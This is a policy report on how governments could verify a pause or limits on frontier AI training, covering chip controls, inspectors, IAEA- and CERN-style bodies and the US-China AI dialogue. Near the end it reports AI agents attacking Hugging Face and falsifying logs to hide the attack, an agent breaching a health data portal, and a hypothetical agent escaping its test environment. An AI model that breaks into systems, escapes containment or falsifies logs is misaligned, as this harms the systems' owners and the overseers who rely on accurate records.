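Another approach limits the connections between groups of chips. During training, the chips have to keep sending each other adjustments to the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of adjustments takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, while a page of text takes up a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. Such a group could answer users' questions but could not take part efficiently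 in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but would not have to see any code. Limiting connections looks like the best compromise among the methods for existing chips, since it probably needs only minor changes to current technology.

### How much inspectors should see

Governments that don't want to wait for better hardware can instead rely on inspectors with broad access to AI companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier companies. They could walk around the premises and read, but not alter, internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They could probably enforce quite detailed rules, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research by themselves.

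Inspectors would also learn how the rival country builds its best models. They could not unlearn this, so if the agreement later collapsed, the visits would have helped the country that was behind to catch up. The leading country therefore has more to lose from this kind of inspection. A government that wants an agreement now has to accept that risk, because hardware that could check compliance without exposing its secrets may be years away.

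This is why experts can disagree about whether verification is possible today. Jeremie Harris's company, Gladstone AI, wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he told the podcaster Liron Shapira that the United States lacks the technology to be confident that China had stopped. Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the technology needs years of work, but think verification is likely feasible even at short notice if governments want it enough to let inspectors in.

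### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause. Manufacturers would replace chips that can train frontier models with "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Two of the researchers, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described the plan to Nautilus. They also summarised it with the economist Barry Eichengreen in the Mint article *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

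Inference means using a finished model, for instance to answer a question. It requires only prediction, the first part of each training step. Prediction accounts for 2 of the 6 FLOP in the 6ND estimate, and a chip for inference never has to do the other 4. Every training step also ends with each chip sharing its results with all the others, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. A chip for inference doesn't have to take part in this exchange.

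Inference also uses hardware differently from training. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip fetches a lot of data from memory but does fairly little arithmetic with it. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, found that the arithmetic units of an ordinary AI chip run at less than 10% of capacity during this work. A designer could therefore remove much of the arithmetic power that training depends on with little effect on the speed of inference.

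Companies already make specialised hardware for commercial reasons. According to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*, Nvidia acquired the inference unit of the chip company Groq for $20 billion in December 2025, and AMD announced a partnership with Cerebras the following July. This only partly supports the plan, because these systems pair the new chips with conventional ones that can also train models. They do so because reading a long prompt takes much more arithmetic than writing the answer. A chip for the pause would have to read prompts quickly and still be useless for training.

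Holliday says the chips would restrict certain operations that training requires, so an existing model could not use them to train its successor. Manufacturers could also make the chips run only models that had passed safety standards.

The strictest version of these chips has the model's weights built into its circuits. Taalas makes chips of this kind. According to AI Central, the company claims that a new model requires changes to only two of about 100 layers of metal wiring, and that it can ship finished cards about two months after receiving the weights. Demand is limited at present because the model in the chip is soon outdated. Mint points out that a pause would largely remove that drawback.

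If the chips work as intended, they also reduce the problem of secrecy. Inspectors would mainly have to examine chip designs and factories, and could leave companies alone to run permitted models on the finished chips.

### Existing chips and the supply chain

Under the plan, governments would register the vast majority of existing ordinary AI chips, check that nobody was training on them, and phase them out as inference-only chips became available. So the pause would at first depend on the same immature verification methods as any other agreement. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists several measures, any one of which would satisfy its author that existing chips were not doing much training, such as accounting for more than 95% of their computation or wiping their memory every few minutes. The author knows of no demonstration that meets these standards.

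Fithian accepts that the tools need more time, but argues that they only have to catch very large violations. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, that would be roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the MIRI limit. The hardwired pause is easier to verify than MIRI's halt largely because it aims to stop people from training models beyond today's best, while MIRI would forbid training much weaker ones.

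The authors expect the supply of new chips to be easier to control. ASML's monopoly is the clearest example. Each of its most advanced lithography machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes when shipped, and the company depends on mirrors from a single German supplier, Zeiss. *AI Breakout Time* adds that a $400 million sale is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one. China has tried to build the whole supply chain at home and can make the second-best type of lithography machine, but according to Fithian it still needs foreign components.

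This would let a handful of governments restrict the chips available to most countries. Imposing a pause on China or the United States would be much harder, and the paper does not propose it. The paper assumes that both countries want a pause, provided each can verify that the other has stopped.

### The cost and the critics

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say a pause is feasible and would probably last if governments implemented it properly. They argue that states would keep the economic benefits of running existing models, but their article in Mint does not estimate what the world would lose by going without better ones. To limit the damage to science, they suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. They also warn that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless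 governments regulated them. This is a serious drawback for anyone worried about concentration of power, because a ban on new frontier models would protect the current leaders from competition.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects pauses in general. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, replies that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries need an agreement. The concern about authoritarian states has less force against a pause that also binds China. Better chips will not resolve the disagreement over whether safety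 needs a year or a decade.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, argues against putting most of the technical and political effort into confirming that chips only run permitted models. The alternative, checking that training stays within agreed limits, is probably harder, but it would let some training continue, and governments that reject a complete stop might accept it.

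The most important weakness of a pause on training is that it does nothing about dangerous models that already exist. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could have run just as well on inference-only chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that once such a model exists, controls on its use matter more than controls on training. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that governments would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running it. Chips that accept only approved models would help, as long as the people approving them could recognise dangerous models.

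The timing of a pause therefore matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause as a trade-off between the danger of using the current AI model for longer and the danger avoided later. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the beginning adds 0.03 to the accumulated hazard and avoids 0.20 afterwards. A pause that begins after about month 13 increases the total hazard, because the AI model in use during the pause is more dangerous. The numbers depend on the paper's assumptions, but the reasoning supports pausing before the dangerous systems arrive.

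### Why about ten years

The authors write that the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. More efficient training would also make cheating easier to hide. *How to Catch a GPU*, which its authors introduce in *Is a pause enforceable?*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce the rule.

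The table shows how many chips could train a model as capable as Astra in the same time, assuming that training Astra took 100,000 chips of the same type.

| Compute needed for the same capability | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth each year | 33,000 chips | 11,000 chips |
| Halves each year | 3,000 chips | 100 chips |
| Falls to a third each year | 400 chips | 2 chips |

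The MIRI draft treats the bottom row as the current rate. Going well beyond Astra would take more chips, but at that rate, even ten times the number needed to match Astra would be fewer than 20 after a decade. A ten-year pause is believable only if progress in training methods slows greatly.

Growth in computing power is a separate problem, which the hardwired plan handles better than an ordinary pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause development from 2035 to 2040. Both countries would keep adding computing power during the pause, so one that secretly broke the agreement could get ahead much faster at the end than at the beginning. The AI Futures Project warns that unused computing power could also cause very rapid progress once an agreement expires. If all new chips are inference-only and governments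 retire the old ones, training capacity shrinks during the pause. The danger would return when factories resumed making ordinary chips, but rebuilding the stock would take time.

### Checking for banned research

There is reason to expect research to slow down during a pause. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and that some of the most important advances show their full benefit only at large scale. Researchers without big clusters would therefore struggle to tell which ideas were worth pursuing.

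But a lot of useful research needs very little hardware. According to an analysis Scher cites, developers produced around half of the improvements in training methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster that would have to be registered under the MIRI draft, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster. To detect this research, inspectors would have to look for people and ideas, which are much harder to count than chips.

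A ban on research is easier to enforce because so few people have the skills to advance the frontier. Scher expects most of them to obey a ban with criminal penalties, and informally estimates that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. He lists 28 ways to check on the rest or make violations less likely, of which encouraging whistleblowers is the most promising against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Whistleblowing needs no new technology and reveals little about companies that follow the rules, but the absence of reports does not prove that nobody is cheating.

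Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows them to do at chemical plants. That treaty also lets them visit any facility in a member state at short notice, and the state cannot refuse, although no member has ever requested such a visit. For companies that openly employ frontier researchers, Scher suggests resident auditors like those at American nuclear power plants, and AI systems that screen all code and report only suspected violations. The screening might protect trade secrets if both sides could trust the AI to do it properly, which nobody can yet guarantee.

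The measures become more troubling as they intrude more on people's lives. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, review of papers before publication, sting operations and lie detectors, although scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening. He acknowledges that some of the measures may prove undesirable. Requiring scientists to submit ideas for approval takes away some of the freedom that makes research possible, whereas inspectors can count a company's chips without stopping its work.

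AI systems may soon do much of this research. They are easier to copy than human experts and harder to find, especially if they are small enough to run on ordinary computers, but governments could monitor them closely without violating a person's privacy. An inference-only chip would not stop such a system from looking for better training methods unless the list of approved models excluded every model that could do this.

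## An inspection agency or a joint laboratory

Governments that agreed to checks like these would have to decide who carries them out. They could use their own officials or create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. A more ambitious idea is to stop competing and develop advanced AI in a shared laboratory. Its supporters usually compare it to CERN, the European centre for particle physics near Geneva.

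Nuclear diplomats faced a similar choice. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Governments instead established the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 and went on running their own nuclear industries.

### What nuclear inspectors can do

The IAEA's founding statute took effect in 1957. The agency has about 180 member states and a regular budget of roughly €400 million a year, to which richer members contribute more. Most of its power to inspect comes from a separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries that join the treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA verify what they declare. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that the treaty recognises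 as nuclear powers have no duty to declare their material or accept inspections.

The inspectors work much like auditors. They weigh material, take samples, seal containers and leave cameras behind, and then they do a sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 90 kg and ends with 309 kg. One kilogram is missing, which is well below the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. This kind of accounting gets weaker as plants get bigger. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, 80 kg could go missing within the margin of error.

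When the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors finds a country in breach, it can report the country to the UN Security Council. No state has a veto on the Board, but five have one on the Council. The IAEA cannot impose sanctions or close a plant by itself.

The IAEA's record is mixed. It confirmed that South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons, but before the 1991 Gulf War it missed a secret programme in Iraq, partly because inspectors concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared. North Korea expelled the inspectors and built a bomb. In September 2026 Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, wrote that inspectors had done no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one visit to a power plant, according to *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026).

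Inspectors can also be blamed for a war. Before Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Grossi had repeatedly said he could not be sure Iran's enrichment programme was entirely peaceful. Iran then accused him of giving Israel an excuse, according to The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026). AI inspectors working under a treaty like MIRI's, which permits military strikes, should expect the same accusation.

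### An IAEA for superintelligence

Three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for "something like an IAEA" in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Their agency would supervise any project above a threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Companies would adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries would follow. Projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit, and each country would decide for itself what an AI may say.

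This is much more power than the IAEA has. Its inspectors check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons, but they do not decide whether a reactor may open. Altman and his colleagues did not say what would happen to a company or country that failed an inspection, which is the hardest part of the design.

Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, argues for an inspection agency on grounds of fairness. Britain and the United States already test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers, and he asks why the other 191 states should go without the same assurance. He thinks developers would cooperate because a good test result is a credential they can cite. That is plausible for voluntary tests, but a company has much less reason to welcome an inspector who can delay its product.

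Inspectors cannot account for model weights as they do for nuclear material. Plutonium is scarce, takes a large industrial plant to produce, and can be weighed. A thief who copies a file of weights gets a working model, but the owner still has the original, so an inspector would find nothing missing. An AI agency would have to count chips instead, with the difficulties already described, and could do little about a dangerous model running on unregistered hardware. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

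A political difference probably matters more. The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead. Both can veto Security Council resolutions, so an agency that relied on the Council for enforcement could not punish either of them.

The IAEA also took decades to get its powers, which is a long time to wait for a working AI inspectorate. According to *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, the agency adopted its first safeguards document four years after its foundation, took the leading role in non-proliferation only with the treaty of 1968, and gained stronger verification powers in 1997, after forty years.

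The same review covers a less intrusive design by Robert Trager and colleagues. Their agency would certify national regulators instead of inspecting companies, and members would put up trade barriers against countries without a certificate. Trade secrets would stay within each country, which makes the scheme easier to accept. But each government would still police its own companies, and American officials who distrust Beijing's word about a Chinese laboratory may not trust a Chinese regulator either. The design suits countries that want access to the American or Chinese market better than it suits the United States and China themselves.

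### How CERN works

Twelve European states founded CERN under a convention that took effect in 1954. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* explains that they pooled their scientific resources because no European country could match those of the United States or the Soviet Union alone. CERN now has 25 member states. Each has one vote on its Council and contributes according to national income. Together they contribute more than a billion Swiss francs a year. The convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results.

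CERN has no authority over anyone else. Any country may build a rival to its largest collider, but none has because the cost is enormous. As a laboratory, CERN has been very successful. Physicists there confirmed the existence of the Higgs boson, and the World Wide Web began as a tool for its researchers.

CERN's members could easily agree on those rules because nobody expected discoveries like the Higgs boson to bring profit or military advantage, so they lost nothing by publishing. A joint AI laboratory would work on a technology that private companies already sell and armies already want, and its most important results might be too dangerous to publish. Even CERN could not keep politics out entirely, and it ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine.

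The cost is on a different scale too. CERN's proposed next collider would take about 15 billion Swiss francs over 12 years. If present trends continue, the largest single AI training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, roughly fifty times as much, according to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

### What people mean by a CERN for AI

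Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, compares AI development to a world where each builder works alone, without enough time or expertise, because builders are not allowed to work together or do not trust each other. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley* he argues that a CERN for AI would let developers pool their knowledge. But the phrase covers projects with quite different aims, and Wright, in a student project on the CERN analogy, complains that it is often unclear whether a proposal is meant to make AI safer or more capable.

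A laboratory for safety research is the closest to the original. *International AI Institutions* describes an "AI Safety Project", proposed by Lewis Ho and colleagues, which would have its own engineers, a great deal of computing power and access to companies' models. It would study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse, and would leave companies free to keep developing models. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that develop frontier models. Models that companies shared with it might also leak. Another objection is that safety researchers, unlike the scientists who built the atomic bomb, do not agree on what they are trying to build.

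Safety research can also be dangerous to publish. A method that makes a small model easier to understand without loss of ability might make a large one much more powerful. So even this laboratory, unlike CERN, would have to keep some secrets.

European politicians usually have something else in mind, such as the European AI Research Council promised by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, which would pool resources as CERN does. *CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that competing in general-purpose AI costs too much for any one European government or company. The think tank's *Building CERN for AI* proposes an institution to develop trustworthy models, probably as a Joint Undertaking, a form of partnership under EU law that needs no new treaty. The EU's actual initiative, RAISE, is mainly about AI for science. CESAER's *Europe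 needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens instead want a single European research centre with CERN's independence and long-term funding.

A European laboratory could make Europe less dependent on a few American companies. It would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because other developers would not have to slow down. If the laboratory reached the frontier, it would add another competitor.

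### A laboratory with no competitors

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go much further and propose making MAGIC the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work people do.) Members would ban all other training runs above a limit. They suggest 10²⁴ FLOP, as in MIRI's draft treaty. Cloud companies would block larger runs, and members would refuse to export AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries that broke the rules or stayed out.

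MAGIC would start with models no more capable than the best of 2023 and try to redesign them so that researchers could prove them safe. It would slowly make them more capable only after proving them safe. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. Since nobody can currently prove this about a general-purpose model, MAGIC would in practice begin as a halt on capability advances, combined with safety research. *Taking control* (2023) presents this as an advantage, because a laboratory with no rivals would have no need to race.

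The laboratory would be far more restrictive than CERN. Its computers would have no internet connection, and its scientists would work in separate compartments and undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They could go to prison for revealing secrets and could not take similar jobs after leaving. Members would share the benefits, starting with medical and scientific discoveries, but not necessarily the research.

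The paper acknowledges that one laboratory would probably make slower progress than many with different ideas. It therefore suggests a network of fewer than ten sites as an alternative, though this would carry some risk to security. It does not discuss whether governments could be persuaded to agree.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, by the research organisation Forethought, sets out a different monopoly, one that would eventually build superintelligence. It would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The paper offers Intelsat as a neglected alternative to CERN, since people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, but does not claim that it is clearly the better model. Members would invest in the project and receive a share of the profits, and they would need permission to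 train models above 10²⁷ FLOP outside it, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This would speed AI up. Forethought accepts the risk because a project far ahead of its competitors would have time to pause at the most dangerous moments. That assumes the people in charge would recognise those moments and be willing to stop, but investors who have just spent $1 trillion would probably be reluctant to do so.

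The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China could join later. If it did not, the monopoly would cover only part of the world and the race with China would go on, possibly faster. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

### Who would be in charge

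MAGIC's designers propose a neutral host such as Singapore but give no voting rules. Forethought does, and it ties votes to ownership:

| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries that keep to the training limit | 10% |
| Later members and companies that buy in | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what principles the AI should follow, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block these decisions but could not make them alone. Forethought argues that giving the other members a say over only a few decisions makes the plan more acceptable to the United States and less likely to become bureaucratic.

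The nine founders together have 67% of the votes, barely more than the two thirds they need. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote them. If companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on offer, and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 78 votes, which is exactly two thirds. The separate count of founders would then be the only check on it. But the draft treaty appended to the proposal mentions only the two-thirds vote, an omission Canada's negotiators would want corrected.

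Voting rules also do not stop a government from sending soldiers into a data centre. CERN's agreements with Switzerland and France protect its premises, and they have been enough for a laboratory with nothing worth seizing. A country that hosted the world's only superintelligence would be far more tempted to seize it.

Forethought therefore adds physical protections. Half the computing power would be outside the United States. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches that could disable the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and split them among the nine founders, so that unlocking them would require at least six.

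Cryptographers know how to split a key in this way. They hide it in a curve,

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

where k is the key and the other coefficients are random numbers. Each founder gets one point on the curve. Any six points determine the whole curve and so reveal k, but five are compatible with every possible key. (In practice the calculation uses a finite set of whole numbers.)

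When the founders want to use the model, the chips need the weights in usable form, and whoever controls the building may be able to copy them. Preventing that would take hardware that is secure against a government, which nobody has yet. The host could also try to disconnect a kill switch before anyone used it. If the contractor were American, as all three of Forethought's examples are, most of the people who knew how to build the next model would be American too.

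The other founders' best protection may be their place in the supply chain, which includes the Dutch lithography machines and their German mirrors. A threat to withhold these would be strong while the project still needed new chips, but much weaker once the data centres were full and the AI could help design replacements. The protection could therefore fail when the founders needed it most.

Countries outside the project would have even less to rely on. Those that kept to the training limit would receive some of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, but they would have no way to enforce that promise.

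### Which should come first

Some campaigners for binding limits on AI, or "red lines", regard the joint laboratory as a distraction. They argue that what is lacking is enforcement and political will, and that more research will not supply either. A safety laboratory with no power over companies would leave their incentives unchanged, and a new public competitor would probably remain generations behind. Merging the leading companies into one supervised project during a pause might help, but their chief executives are very unlikely to agree. Work on red lines has already begun, since leading developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to define the risks they would consider intolerable. They conclude that governments should agree on red lines now and then set up an agency to enforce them.

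This argument is convincing about the European plans, at least as safety measures. The history supports the campaigners less than they suggest, because the IAEA came first and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave it most of its work, followed eleven years later. A weak agency with trained staff may be useful when governments suddenly want a strong one.

Hausenloy and colleagues reply that inspections of finished models come too late, because a system might become dangerous during training. They want people on hand who can watch the training and stop it. Resident inspectors could in principle do the same inside a private company, but they would have to know what to look for.

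A red line is enforceable only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it, and existing tests cannot reliably detect this. Developing better tests requires research, access to the strongest models, and staff who are independent of the companies that sell those models. A safety laboratory could provide all three, and governments could start one without first agreeing to ban anything.

None of this supports starting with a monopoly. A monopoly laboratory needs a worldwide ban on all other frontier training, and someone has to check that countries comply. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves liken this checking to the work of an IAEA for AI. Without such checks, the laboratory would be one more competitor, and probably a slow one. Forethought is working out the details now in case a crisis suddenly makes governments willing to create such a project and leaves little time to design it well.

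The two jobs also belong in separate organisations, because a laboratory that builds the world's most powerful models should not itself certify them as safe. According to Klein and Patrick's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most experts had by then stopped looking for a single institution to govern AI. They expected several overlapping institutions, partly because rival governments that cannot agree on everything may still cooperate on some issues.

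## What the United States and China have agreed

Most of the arrangements described so far need the United States and China to take part, but the two governments have reached only modest agreements. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They did not agree to any training limits, inspections or penalties.

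### Two accounts of one agreement

According to China's brief account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two sides will discuss the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round of talks in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House published the same two commitments, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but it calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. It says both sides agreed to use this term, which does not appear in the Chinese text.

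Since the US government now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, the difference is mostly branding. It could still confuse officials deciding what to report, because an "SI incident" sounds like something only the most powerful systems could cause, while a fairly ordinary agent can break into a computer network. A bigger problem is that the two governments have not said which incidents they would report or what a report would contain.

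China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, led it, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports. Both men are senior enough to get a president's attention. But because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, it may stall when they do, and a quarrel over tariffs is much more likely than an AI emergency.

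### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in charge of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between them.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that Trump said afterwards that at least minimal safeguards would be good, but that the two leaders had not discussed definitions. Back in Washington, he announced "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate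 them.

Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the ministry mentioned no limits on military systems, and that the Americans have not explained how much human involvement is enough. The agreement could require an officer to confirm each strike, or only to approve a whole operation that software then carries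 out.

In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's rule would cover far more, but so far the only evidence for it is one official's description of a private conversation.

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but neither government appears to have announced a result by the start of December. The round was evidently separate from the summit, because the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, still treated the next step as unsettled. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

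Abiri thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This fits Bessent's interest in testing. But the Hugging Face attack showed that these duties would have to start well before release.

### What a warning channel needs

The American and Chinese militaries already have a similar arrangement for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Their officers meet every year to review the rules, and did so in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. A captain who receives a warning at sea can therefore compare the other ship's behaviour with rules that both navies know, but the AI channel has no such rules yet.

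Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. He expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

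Suppose an American company is testing an agent that escapes its test environment and gets into a Chinese provincial health database. The Chinese security team would see an intruder coming from American servers and would have no obvious way to tell a runaway agent from an American spy. Australia has already reported a similar incident, in which it says an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals.

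A company can't warn others about an attack by its own AI agents until it notices the attack. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack says the attack began on 11 July and that the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, so it could not have warned anyone during those nine days. VOA notes that the agents also tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs, so even a prompt warning might have contained false information.

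Next, the company has to tell its government. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the health database counted as a critical incident without endangering anyone, 24 days could pass between the break-in and the report. The report would go to a California state office, which has no channel to Beijing. To be useful, a reporting duty would have to make companies notify the national government within hours, even when they are still unsure what happened.

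Someone then has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. The experts VOA interviewed disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is a likely trigger, in which case the United States would report the break-in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in would probably fall below that threshold if the agent only copied files.

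Chan's threshold would keep the number of reports manageable, but it would leave out intrusions that do little damage and look exactly like espionage. Governments are most likely to misread these intrusions. A better test would be whether the other side could reasonably mistake the incident for a deliberate attack. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson adds that incidents affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

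The warning would need enough detail for China to check it. The United States could list the internet addresses the agent used and say when the company would shut it down. If the activity from those addresses stopped at that moment, China would have some evidence that the warning was genuine. The United States would not have to reveal how the agent got in, which might expose a weakness in Chinese systems and the abilities of an unreleased model. But China would want to know this to repair the damage, so the two governments should agree in advance on what a warning must include.

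Even a well-designed channel has limits. A government caught spying could blame a runaway agent, so a warning is much more believable if it arrives before the victim complains. When someone runs an agent on an open-weight model, there may be no company that knows about the incident and can report it. The other government may also refuse to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

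### What the developers asked for

Some people in the industry wanted governments to do far more than exchange warnings. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned about the race toward AI that improves itself. Days later the company's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) describes the essay as a proposal for action within the frontier companies, then among companies and governments, and finally across the world, including China.

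A frontier developer can carry out the first part of Amodei's proposal by itself, by having independent evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. These commitments are useful, but each company can withdraw its own. The other two parts need governments, because no company can bind its competitors and American companies cannot negotiate on behalf of the United States.

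Calls to slow down differ in what they ask for. Amodei rejected a pause in the second part of his essay, so he wants slower and better-supervised progress toward systems that MIRI would ban. In an essay published on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He urged AI researchers to depart from the "default path", VOA reports. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, shared the essay and drew her own conclusion that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

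Wagman thinks it is fair to ask whether companies that lead a race want it to slow down for commercial reasons, but she finds this suspicion less plausible after Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face. Coxon's resignation is some evidence against it, since he no longer worked for a company that stood to benefit. The chief executives' statements are weaker evidence, because their companies could benefit from a limit on new models.

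The agreement between the United States and China includes none of these requests. The closest match is Bessent's plan to compare testing methods, which does not oblige either country to hold back a model that fails.

### Why the agreement stops there

The United States is ahead in AI, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks this complicates any talks on AI cooperation, according to VOA. He thinks the September agreement may already be near the limit of what the two countries' relationship allows.

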